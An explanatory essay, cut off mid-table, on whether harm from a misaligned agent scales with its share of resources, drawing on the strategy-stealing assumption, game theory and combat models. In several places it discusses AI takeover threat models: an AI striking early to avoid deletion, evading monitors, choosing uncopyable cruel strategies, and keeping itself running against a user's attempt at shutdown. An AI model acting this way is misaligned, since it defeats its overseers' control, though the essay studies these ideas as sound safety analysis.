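# Does harm from a misaligned agent scale with its share of resources?

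## What proportional harm would mean

In writing on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), a misaligned agent is a human or AI whose aims conflict with those of most others. Much of that writing concerns a single AI system that overtakes everyone else, but a world could also have many powerful agents, most with acceptable aims and a few misaligned. If the misaligned agents hold 1% of the world's resources, does the world lose about 1% of what it could have had?

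Under the proportionality assumption, an agent that holds a share s of all resources causes about a fraction s of the harm it would cause if it held everything. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers a specific case, in which unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control the rest. He writes that one might then hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources will, in expectation, go to things that humans like. This hope depends on the assumption in the title, that a similar-sized group of humans can match any strategy an unaligned AI uses to gain influence.

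The answer determines whether it is enough to align a majority of powerful AI systems or whether nearly all of them must be aligned. In Billy Perrigo's interview *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, described the future as "my good AI against your bad AI", with smarter, well-behaved systems taking down the others as police and armies do. This claim is stronger than proportionality because it implies that a small minority of misaligned systems does less harm than its share of resources. Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open-source AI.

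Very small shares matter too. According to *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an AI that expects its developers to delete it may prefer a poor chance of takeover to certain defeat. Such an agent would act early, while it was still weak. We should therefore ask what an agent could do with a tenth of a percent of resources, as well as with ten percent.

### What counts as harm, and what counts as share

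Harm can come from displacement, which means taking resources or influence that others would have used, or from destruction, which means ruining things so that nobody has them. Suppose a valley has a hundred equal farms along one river, so each owner has 1% of the land. If one owner grows a crop that nobody else wants, the valley's useful harvest falls by 1%. If the same owner poisons the river upstream of all the others, the whole harvest fails. Christiano makes the same distinction in his post, writing that people today affect the long run mostly by changing the relative weights of different preferences, "or by causing extinction".

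By definition, an agent cannot displace more than it ends up holding, so an agent that starts with 1% and stays there displaces 1%. Destruction has no such limit, because the amount an agent ruins is not defined by the amount it holds. Some agents do both. In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) imagined "locust-like" agents that value growth and consumption for their own sake and would burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. They take the galaxy from others and then leave nothing of it, which counts as destruction.

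Harm here means the difference between a world that contains the misaligned agent and the same world with that agent's share of resources held by others. This baseline draws on a distinction in Carlsmith's talk between competition that leaves every participant worse off, such as an arms race that all sides would rather avoid, and competition that puts good values at a disadvantage. Agents with decent aims can also waste enormous sums in an arms race, so that waste should not be attributed to a misaligned minority.

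Proportional harm also means expected harm. A guaranteed loss of 1% and a 1% chance of losing everything both have an expected loss of 1%. They are very different prospects, but expected harm alone doesn't distinguish them.

Share also needs a careful definition, because an agent's shares of wealth, income, computing power and military force can all differ. For example, a country with 1% of world income might spend 10% of it on arms, while everyone else spends 2%. Its military budget is then 0.1% of world income and the rest of the world's is 1.98%, so it accounts for 4.8% of world military spending. If it causes 4.8% of the possible harm, that harm is proportional to its share of military spending but almost five times its share of income. Christiano gives a similar case, in which an AI with 1% of resources uses all of them to influence the long-run future, while humans use only a tenth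 of theirs. The AI then accounts for about 9% of the resources used for that purpose. Shares are even harder to measure when an agent can use resources it doesn't own.

### Five shapes

Write H(s) for the fraction of the possible harm that an agent with share s causes. The proportionality assumption is the straight line H = s. Four other shapes are useful for comparison:

- an amplified line, H = 5s, on which harm is always five times the share until it reaches 100%;
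- a concave curve, H = √s, on which the first resources do the most damage and later ones add less;
- a convex curve, H = s², on which small agents do almost nothing and each further unit of share adds more than the last;
- a threshold, here at 5%, below which the agent does no harm and above which it can do all of it.

The factor of five, the exponents and the 5% are illustrations and do not come from any measurement.

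| Share s | H = s | H = 5s, at most 100% | H = √s | H = s² | Threshold at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 3.2% | 0.0001% | 0% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 0.01% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 32% | 1% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 71% | 25% | 100% |

At a share of 1%, the estimates of harm range from nothing to 10% of everything. The amplified line gives at least as much harm as the square root for shares of 4% and above, but less for smaller shares. At 0.1%, the square root gives more than six times as much harm as the amplified line.

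Amplification and curvature are different failures of the proportionality assumption. Amplification means that harm is a constant multiple of share. Anyone who knows the multiple can correct for it, and an agent with half the share still does half the harm. Curvature means that harm rises more or less than proportionally with share, so no single multiple can correct for it. On the square-root curve, for example, the ratio of harm to share is 32 at a share of 0.1%, 10 at 1%, 3.2 at 10% and 1.4 at 50%.

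The effect of reducing an agent's share depends on how harm scales with it. Suppose a government cuts a misaligned agent's share of resources from 1% to 0.5%. On either line, harm falls by half. On the square-root curve, it falls only from 10% to about 7%. On the convex curve, it falls by three quarters. With a threshold of 5%, the cut makes no difference, because the agent was already harmless.

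A single case is not enough to tell the two failures apart. An agent with 1% of resources that causes 10% of the possible harm fits both a line with a multiple of ten and the square-root curve. The line and the curve give different results only at other sizes. For an agent with 0.01% of resources, the line gives 0.1% of the harm and the curve gives 1%. So one example of a small group that did great damage is evidence against H = s, but poor evidence about which shape should replace it.

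Amplification must also shrink as an agent's share grows, because no agent can hold more than the whole. If a country has a share s of world income and spends five times as large a fraction of its income on arms as everyone else, its share of world military spending is 5s/(1 + 4s). With 1% of world income, its military share is 4.8%, close to five times its income share. With 10% of world income, its military share is 36%, and with half, it is 83%. The relationship is therefore concave, although it looks linear among small agents.

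### Splitting one agent into a hundred

To test whether harm is proportional to an agent's share of resources, we can compare one agent that has 1% with a hundred independent agents that have 0.01% each, all with the same bad aims. The total share is the same in both cases, so if harm is proportional, the total harm should be the same too.

On the line H = s, each small agent causes 0.01% of the possible harm, so the hundred together cause 1%, as the single agent did. On the amplified line, the total stays at 5%. Replacing the single agent with a hundred small ones doesn't change the total even when harm is amplified, which is the clearest sign that amplification differs from curvature.

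On the square-root curve, the single agent caused 10% harm. When a hundred agents split the same resources, each causes 1%, since the square root of 0.0001 is 0.01, and their harms add up to 100%. Adding overstates the total if the agents ruin the same things. If each destroys 1% of what the others have left, the total is about 63%, which is still several times what the single agent caused. On the convex curve, splitting the resources reduces the harm, from 0.01% for the single agent to 0.0001% for the hundred together.

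If an agent with share s is divided into n equal agents, each does harm H(s/n). Their total harm is n × H(s/n), which equals s times the harm per unit of share at the smaller size. The test therefore compares harm per unit of share for large and small agents. Division raises total harm if small agents do more harm per unit than large ones, and lowers it if they do less.

If an agent needs a threshold share of resources to do harm, dividing it can reduce or increase the danger, depending on the size of the pieces. Suppose the threshold is 5%. An agent with 1% does no harm, whether or not it is split. Splitting an agent with 10% into a hundred agents with 0.1% each removes the danger completely, because they are all below the threshold. But splitting an agent with 20% into two halves creates two agents that can each do all the harm.

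Breaking up concentrated power makes sense if harm is convex in share, because bad actors with small shares then do almost no harm. If harm is concave, the same policy increases the danger, and the main concern is small capabilities spreading to many agents. If harm is linear, breaking up power makes no difference. All of this assumes that the hundred agents are independent. A hundred copies of one AI system that act together on the same cue count as one agent with 1%.

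### From influence to value

Suppose a misaligned agent takes 1% of all influence over the future and never gets more. It doesn't follow that everyone else loses 1% of what they care about. In a comment on Christiano's post, the writer Wei Dai pointed out that people conflate the claim that humans can capture their share of flexible influence (influence whose holder can decide later how to use it) with the claim that capturing it leads to an acceptable outcome. The second claim needs assumptions about human values that the first does not.

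A misaligned agent that takes one percent of influence reduces value by exactly one percent if value rises linearly with resources and the agent's share is worthless to everyone else.

Whether losing a share of resources does proportional harm depends on what people value, and some moral views are easy to satisfy. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives an example in which people with common-sense values turn the Milky Way into their utopia while total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, take all the other galaxies. Both groups get nearly the best future they can imagine. Losing 1% of all galaxies would barely harm the people in the Milky Way, provided they kept their own, but the utilitarians would lose very nearly 1% of what they value. This difference also affects expected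 harm. People whose wants one galaxy can satisfy should hardly mind a certain loss of 1% of resources, but they should mind a 1% chance of losing everything as much as anyone else does. Forethought also suggests that great wealth may push people towards linear preferences, under which value rises in proportion to resources, because they will already have satisfied their other preferences.

The value fragility thesis supports the condition that the lost share is worthless. According to this thesis, if two agents have even slightly different values, a future that one of them optimises very hard will be worth little to the other. If that is right, nearly all the value of the misaligned agent's 1% is lost. The loss is smaller if the agent cares somewhat about what others want or if its values overlap with theirs.

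Fragility is a bigger problem for the other 99%. "Good hands" may mean people and AI systems whose values are roughly right, and if value is fragile, roughly right values may be worth very little. Dividing power among many such agents does not obviously help. If one fills its part of the universe with paperclips, another with staples and another with thumbtacks, someone who cares about none of these is no better off than under a single paperclip-maker. Division clearly helps if one agent holds exactly the values in question, because that agent's share then serves those values. It may also help because rivals stop one another from going to extremes, though it is hard to find a concrete way this would benefit a third party. The best evidence that it might is ordinary life, where a selfish person with a few billionths of the world's power can still live well because law and custom leave such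 people a little of their own. No one knows whether powerful AI systems would maintain a custom like that.

In his talk, Carlsmith starts from the more modest assumption that a good long-term future requires agents with good values to hold at least a decent amount of power, a much looser standard than 99%. He grants that even this is not obvious. On that assumption, a small misaligned share does little damage as long as it stays small and doesn't ruin anything.

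Value also depends on whether people cooperate. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a million people who each own a galaxy. Each values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as a good that everybody shares, and cares nothing for other people's simulations. Acting alone, they all make simulations. If they all agree to make the shared good instead, each gets a million galaxies' worth of something they value a thousandth as much, which is a thousandfold gain. If 1% are misaligned and refuse, but the other 990,000 keep to the agreement, the gain is 990-fold, so 1% of influence has removed 1% of the value. If the refusals make the agreement collapse, everyone goes back to making simulations, and the same 1% of influence has removed 99.9% of the value.

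The loss can even exceed the whole value of a future in which all resources are spent well. Forethought notes that on many moral views bad things weigh more than good ones, or take fewer resources to produce, so a small fraction of resources spent on carrying out threats could cancel most of the value of the future. Suppose that each unit of resources spent on making things worse cancels the good from k units spent well. If a misaligned agent spends a share s this way, the net value is (1 − s) − ks, and the loss compared with a world where all resources are spent well is (1 + k)s. For a share of 1%, the loss is 2% if k = 1 and 51% if k = 50. At k = 99 the misaligned 1% cancels everything that the other 99% produce, and for larger k the net value is negative. The loss is still proportional to the share, so halving the share halves the loss, and dividing the same share among a hundred independent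 misaligned agents leaves the loss unchanged.

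## The argument from symmetry

The best argument for proportionality rests on symmetry. If a misaligned agent with 1% of the world's resources has a good plan for gaining influence, then anyone else with 1% could follow the same plan and expect the same result. If everyone else uses the other 99% equally well, the misaligned agent should end up with about 1% of all influence, the same share it started with.

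Christiano takes this reasoning from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, which proves a version of it for a simple kind of game.

### Taylor's game

In the game, n players simultaneously choose an action from the same list. The payoffs may also depend on a fact about the world, X, that the players don't know. Each player then receives a non-negative share of a prize, and the shares always add up to 1, hence the name "unit-sum". The game is symmetric if a player's share depends on what everyone does and not on who they are, so that two players who swapped actions would also swap shares.

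To apply this to misaligned agents, suppose each player represents an equal unit of resources and the prize is influence over the future. In a game of 100 players, an agent with 1% of resources is one player, and an agent with 10% is a coalition of ten who choose their actions together. A coalition's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which can involve chance. For example, two players might toss a coin and both play one action on heads and another on tails.

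Under Taylor's Theorem 2, a coalition that has at least (k − 1)/k of the players and knows the other players' policies can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the prize in expectation, where k is any whole number above 1. For example, half the players can secure at least half the prize, and 99% can secure at least 99%. This guarantee holds for any X.

To see how the proof works, suppose ten of the hundred players form a misaligned coalition and the other ninety oppose it. The ninety divide into nine teams of ten, and each team plays the misaligned coalition's policy, making its own random choices. The ten teams now differ only in name, and names don't affect shares, so they all have the same expected share. Shares add up to 100%, so each team's expected share is 10%, which leaves the majority with 90%.

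In the general case, the majority may have players left over. If it has at least (k − 1)/k of the n players, its opponents number at most n/k. The majority can then form k − 1 teams that match the opponents in size and copy their strategy, while any leftover players do anything. The k teams have equal expected shares, which can't total more than the whole prize, so the opponents expect at most 1/k of it. The majority gets the rest, including whatever the leftover players win. If the majority faces several hostile coalitions, it can treat them as one and copy them all together.

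The majority can copy without finding out X, because an action that suits the true state of the world suits every team that plays it. It also doesn't have to coordinate better than its opponents, since only members of the same team have to agree with each other.

To use its opponents' policy, an agent must know that policy in a form that also works from its own position. The best way to gain resources depends on an agent's circumstances. "Dig behind the house" helps only a landowner who has ore there, but any landowner can follow the rule "survey your land and dig where the ore is richest". The theorem requires general rules like the second, and nobody has shown that an observer can always infer such a rule from another agent's behaviour.

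The game also leaves out timing. All the players act once, at the same time, so none can win by striking before the others notice a threat. Knowing that attacking first was the right policy is little help to a player who learns it only after a surprise attack.

### A majority can take nearly everything

Copying limits how much a misaligned minority can expect to get, but it doesn't guarantee the minority any minimum. Taylor's Theorem 1 shows that for any number of players and any margin, however small, there is a symmetric unit-sum game in which every coalition with more than half the players can secure the whole prize except for that margin, leaving the rest with at most that margin.

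In one such game, a hundred players each name a number from 1 to 1,000, and those who named the most popular number divide the prize equally. A coalition of 51 secretly picks a random number for all its members to name, so that number always wins. Each of the other 49 players has a one in a thousand chance of guessing it. Together they expect less than 0.1% of the prize, although they make up 49% of the players.

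So no policy can protect a minority in every symmetric game, which is reassuring if the minority is misaligned but alarming if the people with decent aims are the minority. Symmetry alone therefore doesn't imply that harm is proportional to resources. If a misaligned agent holds 1% of resources, symmetry implies that displacement can be held to at most 1%, and the true figure could be close to zero.

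However, the near-total victory depends on keeping the number secret. If one of the 49 outsiders learns it in time and tells the others, all hundred players name it and the 49 receive 49%. A large coalition has more members who might leak, so spying probably favours the small side. Copying is less vulnerable to leaks, because each team in the majority shares its plans among only as many people as the opponent does.

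### Sixty percent of the players, half the prize

Copying gives smaller majorities a weaker guarantee than one might expect. Suppose five players each name red or blue, and those who named the rarer colour divide the prize equally. If everyone names the same colour, each player gets a fifth of the prize. Two players form a pair, and one always names red while the other always names blue. The other three can see this and choose freely.

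| The three name | Players on red | Players on blue | The pair's share | The three's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| three red | 4 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| two red, one blue | 3 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| one red, two blue | 2 | 3 | 50% | 50% |
| three blue | 1 | 4 | 100% | 0% |

The pair makes up 40% of the players but always gets at least 50% of the prize. If each player pays an equal stake to enter, the other three lose money as a group whatever they do.

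Copying goes wrong here because the majority has a player left over. Two of the three can imitate the pair by each naming a different colour, and these two pairs then do equally well. The third has to join one of the colours, which makes it the more common one, and so gets nothing. The two pairs split what would have been that player's share, so half of it goes from the majority to the minority.

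The same construction works for a minority of any size. In a game with n players, each player chooses one of m colours, and those on the rarest colours divide the prize equally. A minority of m players can put one member on each colour. If the rarest colours have c players each, exactly one player on each belongs to the minority, so the minority takes 1/c of the prize. Since c is at most n/m rounded down to a whole number, the minority gets at least 1 divided by that number. Copying caps the minority's share at exactly this amount, so no other policy could give the majority a better guarantee in every game.

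| Minority's share of players | Most the minority can secure | Guaranteed to the majority | Minority's result relative to its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 50% | 1.25 |
| 34% | 50% | 50% | 1.47 |
| 33% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 1.01 |
| 26% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 1.28 |
| 10% | 10% | 90% | 1 |
| 1.5% | 1.52% | 98.48% | 1.01 |
| 1% | 1% | 99% | 1 |

The share of the prize a coalition is guaranteed rises in steps. Growing from 66% to 67% of the players raises it from half to two thirds. A few players either way therefore matter a great deal to anyone who hopes to control a minority of a third by holding the other two thirds.

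For small minorities the steps hardly matter. With this trick, a minority of less than half the players always gets less than one and a half times its share, and a minority of about 1% gains at most an extra hundredth of its share. If an agent with 1% of the world's resources can do much more than 1% of the harm, the reason must be that the world differs from a symmetric unit-sum game.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

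Christiano applies Taylor's result to AI by supposing that humans, who hold 99% of resources, divide into 99 groups that each do as well as the unaligned AI. This relies on the strategy-stealing assumption, that each group can match any strategy the AI uses. The influence the groups gain has to be flexible because people don't yet know what they want in the long run, whereas an AI that wants paperclips can start making them at once.

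The name "strategy-stealing" comes from the theory of two-player games such as noughts and crosses. If both players have the same moves available and an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a sure way to win. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move, then follow the same strategy and win too, which is impossible. The first player doesn't need to watch the opponent or take anything from them. Similarly, Christiano explained in the comments that an aligned AI would find a plan by whatever method its rival had used, rather than observe the rival's plan and imitate it.

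The assumption is most plausible for ordinary ways of accumulating wealth. An aligned AI can run the same business as an unaligned one, and the only difference is who receives the money. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives the example of a hedge fund with a million dollars that hands $100,000 to a competitor by mistake. If the fund divides its remaining $900,000 among nine smaller funds that invest the way the competitor does, it can expect to keep 90% of the combined wealth.

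Christiano also treats the prize as fixed because he thinks what people can eventually achieve depends mainly on distant stars, which nobody can affect yet. Faster expansion into space would bring more stars within reach, but only slightly more, because present choices shift that expansion by decades and astronomical changes take far longer. He also expects groups with different preferences to reach efficient bargains eventually. Wei Dai replied that coordination might remain hard, especially across cosmic distances.

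Christiano writes that a majority can copy a minority but not the other way round, because some strategies depend on how common an agent's values are. For instance, an agent might choose to work mainly with others who share its values. People whose values are at least as common can do the same and find as many partners, but people with rarer values can't. Political strategies are harder to copy. A parliament with obscure procedures may give some factions an opening that others lack, and a majority could respond only by keeping the option of setting up a different parliament. Christiano isn't sure that even this would be enough.

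People may fail to copy a strategy because they don't understand it or because they can't carry it out. In *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, a hedge fund may be unable to copy a competitor that hides its methods or relies on machine-learning engineers the fund doesn't have. Understanding a strategy can reduce the need for skill, and the reverse is also true. A fund that obtained the competitor's code and data could use the method without equally good engineers, while a fund with excellent people might need no more guidance than to make as much money as possible. The post concludes that research into how AI systems work internally could help people match AI strategies by describing those strategies in enough detail to use.

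Christiano concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on while studying how it might fail. On the post's page, 23 readers estimated the probability that this conclusion is right. The median estimate was 28%, and only four were above 50%. The respondents were forum volunteers, so these figures don't represent the views of the field.

### Eleven ways it could fail

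Christiano lists eleven possible failures. In a comment on his post, Lukas Finnveden sorted most of them by cause, and his groups closely match the conditions of Taylor's game: everyone has the same moves, the prize is fixed, and players want only a larger share of it. The table uses Finnveden's groups and adds separate labels for the two failures he left out.

| Condition that fails | Failure | Christiano's judgement |
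|---|---|---|
| Same moves for all | People can build capable AI but can't make it pursue human aims | The most important failure |
| Same moves for all | Institutions with easily measured goals outgrow the rest | Real, but less worrying than AI |
| Same moves for all | AIs with simple, explicit aims cooperate better than people do | Probably not a big problem |
| Same moves for all | People depend on bodies and ecosystems that an AI can threaten | Storing people to revive later would work, but most would hate it |
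| Same moves for all | Manipulating a person redirects the AI that serves that person | Easier to defend against, if people accept isolation |
| Same moves for all | Some values are easier to talk people into than others | More important than either weakness above |
| Fixed prize | An agent demands more by threatening to destroy everything | Could be a big deal; no firm view |
| Fixed prize | An agent that doesn't mind destruction takes risks others avoid | Probably not a big deal |
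| Only influence matters | People spend on the present while an AI spends on the future | Mostly a small effect, though he isn't confident |
| Lasting aims | Later generations want different things from earlier ones | About a tenth as worrying as other changes in values |
| Unclear | Some civilisations like ours may exist inside simulations | Very strange, with no obvious effect on copying |

The first failure is worse than the others because it leaves humans unable to copy the AI's strategy. If every sufficiently capable AI wants paperclips, building one is an excellent plan for someone who wants paperclips and useless for everyone else. Humans could then not use their 99% of resources to achieve anything comparable. Rohin Shah, who summarised the post in a comment, had a related doubt about the assumption that humans start with 99%. If people fail to solve alignment and deploy AI anyway,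 he would expect misaligned systems to end up with most resources, not 1%. A 99% human majority is more plausible if people have mostly solved alignment and a few bad systems appear through accident or malice.

Human weakness doesn't always give AI an advantage. An AI can release a plague or ruin an ecosystem without harming itself, but Christiano points out that it depends on complicated infrastructure, which may be more or less fragile than the natural world that people rely on.

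Finnveden added a case in which the prize isn't fixed. Suppose spending one unit on preventing a catastrophe brings benefits worth ten units, spread in proportion to resources. A group with 99% of resources gets back 9.9 units for each one it spends, and a group with 1% gets back 0.1. The small group does better by leaving the spending to the large one, and its own share grows as a result.

Agents also differ in their scruples. If the fastest way to gain influence involves cruelty, decent agents may understand it and still refuse to use it. Wei Dai suggested that an unaligned AI might even choose a cruel strategy, such as running large numbers of suffering programs, so that nobody else would copy it. Christiano replied that he wasn't sure this was possible. He does accept in the post that strong scruples about how to gain resources probably break the assumption, unless the majority can agree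 to crush anyone who lacks them.

Carlsmith's locust-like agents raise a similar problem for the argument. A utilitarian and a paperclip-maker can compete in exactly the same way until they spend the resources they have gathered. But if burning a galaxy is the quickest way to reach the next one, an agent that wants to use galaxies can copy the locusts only by destroying the galaxies it wants to use.

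### Whether an obedient AI can keep up

Wei Dai's main objection, in the comments on Christiano's post, applies even if people can build AI systems that do what their users want. Many safety researchers hope to make AI corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and leaves its users in control. Christiano's version relies on AI that serves its users' short-term preferences. Dai saw a conflict between respecting those preferences and winning a long competition. People make mistakes about what will matter later, such as failing to understand subtle long-range plans. An AI that defers to them will repeat these mistakes, while its unaligned rival plans as far ahead as it can.

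Dai gave the example of a person playing chess against a superhuman AI. The person may know the AI is gaining better positions but can't use that knowledge. The only remedy is to let another AI make every move, playing directly to win, which means giving up any preferences about how to play.

Christiano answered that he had in mind a broader wish than "start a car company", something closer to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". If the user expects the resources that rivals are gathering to be more useful, the AI should gather those too, by the user's own standards. It would use the same facts about gaining influence that an unaligned AI might discover, so it needn't fall behind.

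Dai objected that this made "short-term preferences" mean two different things. Christiano's earlier writing had described an assistant that understands its user wants an appointment on Tuesday, or wants one bug fixed without causing others. Serving wishes like these seems safe but doesn't make an AI competitive. An AI told to acquire influence might compete well, but its user can't easily check what it is doing. Christiano replied that the narrow examples described one step in training. The AI that people finally deployed would learn from a still more capable system, and its judgement of which resources matter would reflect everything an unaligned AI knew. He used "preferences" to mean what people would want after careful reflection, not what they happen to say.

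Dai then asked what would happen if such an AI concluded that its user, on reflection, would want it to keep running, while the user was trying to switch it off. Christiano accepted that people might not, on reflection, want an AI that takes correction. He thought it might still be wise, for robustness, to require the AI to take correction in all cases.

Christiano's reply answers the chess objection only if the AI may make moves that its user can't follow, because a user who insists on understanding each move will lose to a better player. The user then has to trust the AI's judgement. Strategy-stealing therefore requires AI that people can rely on when they can't check its reasoning, not just AI that obeys clear instructions. Christiano thought the main way the plan would go wrong was a failure to make an AI try to do the right thing.

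### Dominance and upkeep in recent arguments

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, the Harvard computer scientist Barak (2025) uses similar reasoning about shares without relying on exact symmetry. He claims that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. His example of a dangerous agent that the world has so far survived is Kim Jong Un, whose country is estimated to have more than 50 nuclear bombs. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, Barak explained that he meant an AI that others completely dominate, as the United States dominates North Korea, not a near-equal such as Russia. He didn't regard a good outcome as guaranteed.

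This argument depends on a large enough advantage, whereas strategy-stealing depends on equal resources bringing equal returns. A commenter in the same discussion replied that even a huge relative advantage may not be enough, because defenders must deal with every dangerous technology in time, and some defences require a minimum amount of resources. In 1825 humanity couldn't have stopped an asteroid within a few years, no matter how its resources were divided. Similarly, a majority with 99% of all resources can't defend itself if the defence it needs takes more resources than exist.

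*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) raises a different difficulty. Its model compares AI variants that leave some of their resources to humans with misaligned variants that keep everything, and it assumes that variants grow in proportion to what they keep. An aligned variant can copy everything a misaligned one does to earn resources, but it can't keep as much of them and still be aligned.

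Suppose that aligned variants leave humans 10% of their resources and keep 90%. If monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and take 40% of what those have, a misaligned variant loses 20% on average. It keeps only 80%, so misaligned variants die out. If the monitors catch only a fifth, a misaligned variant loses 8% on average and keeps 92%, so misaligned variants spread. They spread whenever their expected loss is smaller than the share that aligned variants give up. Christiano had allowed for something similar but expected the unaligned side to gain only a one-time advantage, and the majority might recover its loss by taxing savers. In Mohseni's model, the advantage recurs in every round of growth.

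The outcome can also depend on how common misaligned variants already are. If the monitors are themselves AI systems drawn from the same population, they catch fewer offenders as misalignment spreads among them. Mohseni derives a tipping point at a misaligned share of 1 − x/L, where x is the share that aligned variants leave to humans and L is the expected loss when misaligned variants are very rare. With x at 10% and L at 20%, the tipping point is 50%, and a misaligned share of 1% dies out. If x is 19% instead, the tipping point drops to 5%, so a misaligned share of 1% still dies out, but a share of 6% eventually takes over.

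## Contests of strength

Taylor's theorem applies to every symmetric unit-sum game, so it limits what a small agent can win but doesn't give the amount it would win in a particular kind of conflict. When two sides fight, that amount depends on how an advantage in strength turns into success. Economists describe this with a contest success function, a formula that takes each side's investment in the conflict and gives the expected result. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, Jack Hirshleifer (1989) noted that the result can be either a chance of winning the whole prize or a share of it. He had in mind wars, elections, strikes, lawsuits and rivalry between siblings.

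### How decisive strength is

The most common version is the ratio form,

p = A^m / (A^m + D^m),

where A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's and p is the attacker's chance of winning. The exponent m measures how decisive an advantage is. Two equal sides each have a 50% chance whatever m is, but a higher m makes any lead in strength count for more.

Suppose a misaligned agent has 1% of all forces and everyone else fights together with the other 99%. If m = 1, the agent's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. If m = 2, it is 1/(1 + 99²), or about 0.01%. If m = 0.5, it is 1/(1 + √99), or about 9%.

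| Agent's share of forces | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 25% | 10% | 1.2% |
| 25% | 37% | 25% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Proportionality is therefore the special case m = 1. For small shares, the chance of winning is close to s^m, so the result is close to the square-root curve when m = 0.5 and to the convex curve H = s² when m = 2.

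Economists often use m = 1, but mainly for convenience. In *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) adopt it "for simplicity" in most of their work on conflict. They add that economists typically assume m is at most 1 because this ensures the models have an equilibrium in which neither side chooses at random. So the popularity of m = 1 is not evidence that real conflicts are proportional.

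Skaperdas and Vaidya also allow for a built-in advantage, such as better weapons or favourable geography. If m = 1 and each of the agent's units counts as five, an agent with 1% of forces has a 5/(5 + 99), or 4.8%, chance of winning. This is the same amplification as in the earlier example of military spending, whereas an m other than 1 makes the relationship between harm and share of forces curved.

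### Why the majority might divide its forces

When m is below 1, an agent with 1% of forces wins more than 1% of the time. This appears to contradict Taylor's result, but it happens because the majority enters the contest as a single side. In Hirshleifer's formula for several contestants, each one's chance of winning is its investment raised to the power m, divided by the sum of that quantity for all contestants. If the majority divides into 99 groups of one unit each, all hundred contestants are equal, and the agent's chance is 1% for every value of m.

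If m = 0.5, the majority can cut the agent's chance from 9% to 1% by dividing. If the agent also divided, into a hundred agents with 0.01% of the resources each, they would have a combined chance of 50% against a united majority. But if the majority then divided into 9,900 groups of the same size, the agents' combined chance would fall back to 1%. If m = 2, the majority should stay together, because dividing would raise the agent's chance from 0.01% to 1%.

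Low decisiveness therefore helps a small agent only if the majority can't divide its effort into separate attempts. The majority can do this in a race to make a discovery, where 99 laboratories can each try, but not when its army has to defend a single bridge.

### When the gap matters more than the ratio

Hirshleifer thought the ratio form was wrong for many conflicts. It implies that a side that spends nothing on fighting loses everything if its opponent spends anything at all. In practice the loser often keeps something, because even an unopposed victor has to find the spoils and carry them off. He proposed an alternative that depends on the difference between the two sides' forces:

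p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(D − A))),

where k measures how much each unit of difference matters.

With k = 0.04, one of the values Hirshleifer plotted, an agent with one unit against 99 has a 1.95% chance of winning. With no forces at all, it would still have a 1.87% chance, so halving its forces would barely lower its chance. The chance also depends on the absolute gap between the two sides, so it can change as both invest more even if their shares stay the same.

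Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit open battlefields where both sides have full information and weapons that stay effective, and the difference form to suit conflicts with places to hide, poor information and victors who get tired or distracted. A small agent would prefer the second kind of conflict. Under the ratio form, an agent with 1% of forces does better than its share only if m is below 1 or its units are better than everyone else's.

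### Lanchester's laws

In *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), the engineer F. W. Lanchester described how two armies wear each other down. We can use his equations to calculate how much better those units would have to be in two kinds of combat.

The linear law applies to hand-to-hand fighting. A soldier with a sword can fight only the enemies within reach, so most of a larger army has to wait. If 200 soldiers fight 100 equally good ones, each side loses 100 and the larger army has 100 left. Under this law, an army's strength is its number of soldiers multiplied by their individual effectiveness. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) also applies a linear law to modern indirect fire, such as shelling an area without aiming at individual targets.

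The square law applies to aimed fire at a distance. Every soldier can shoot at once, so a larger army inflicts losses faster, and its opponent has fewer people left to shoot back. Suppose A attackers face D defenders, each attacker puts a enemies out of action per hour, and each defender puts d out of action. The attackers then lose dD soldiers per hour and the defenders lose aA. The quantity aA² − dD² therefore stays constant throughout the battle, so an army's strength is the effectiveness of each soldier multiplied by the square of the army's numbers.

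The Strategist's *Geek of the week* gives an example from air combat. If 20 aircraft fight 10 equally good ones to the end, the larger force wins with 17 left. If the 10 are twice as good, the larger force still wins, with 14 left. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) explains that an army outnumbered two to one must be four times as effective just to reach a stalemate, in which both sides wear down to nothing.

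To draw when outnumbered 99 to 1, an agent needs units 99 times as effective under the linear law and 99² = 9,801 times as effective under the square law. According to *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021), an army can make up for poor skills with a small increase in numbers under the square law, but not under the linear law.

Lanchester's square law differs from the ratio form with m = 2 because Lanchester's equations leave nothing to chance, so the stronger side always wins. Hirshleifer describes them as the limit of the ratio form as m goes to infinity. An agent with 1% of forces and ordinary units cannot win under either law. Its chance of victory jumps from zero to certainty at a threshold, once its strength exceeds everyone else's.

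Even so, the agent can do damage before it loses. The next table assumes that the two sides have 100 units between them, that the agent's units are no better than the other side's, and that the agent fights until it has no units left.

| Agent's units | Majority's losses, linear law | Majority's losses, square law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.56 |
| 25 | 25 | 4.3 |

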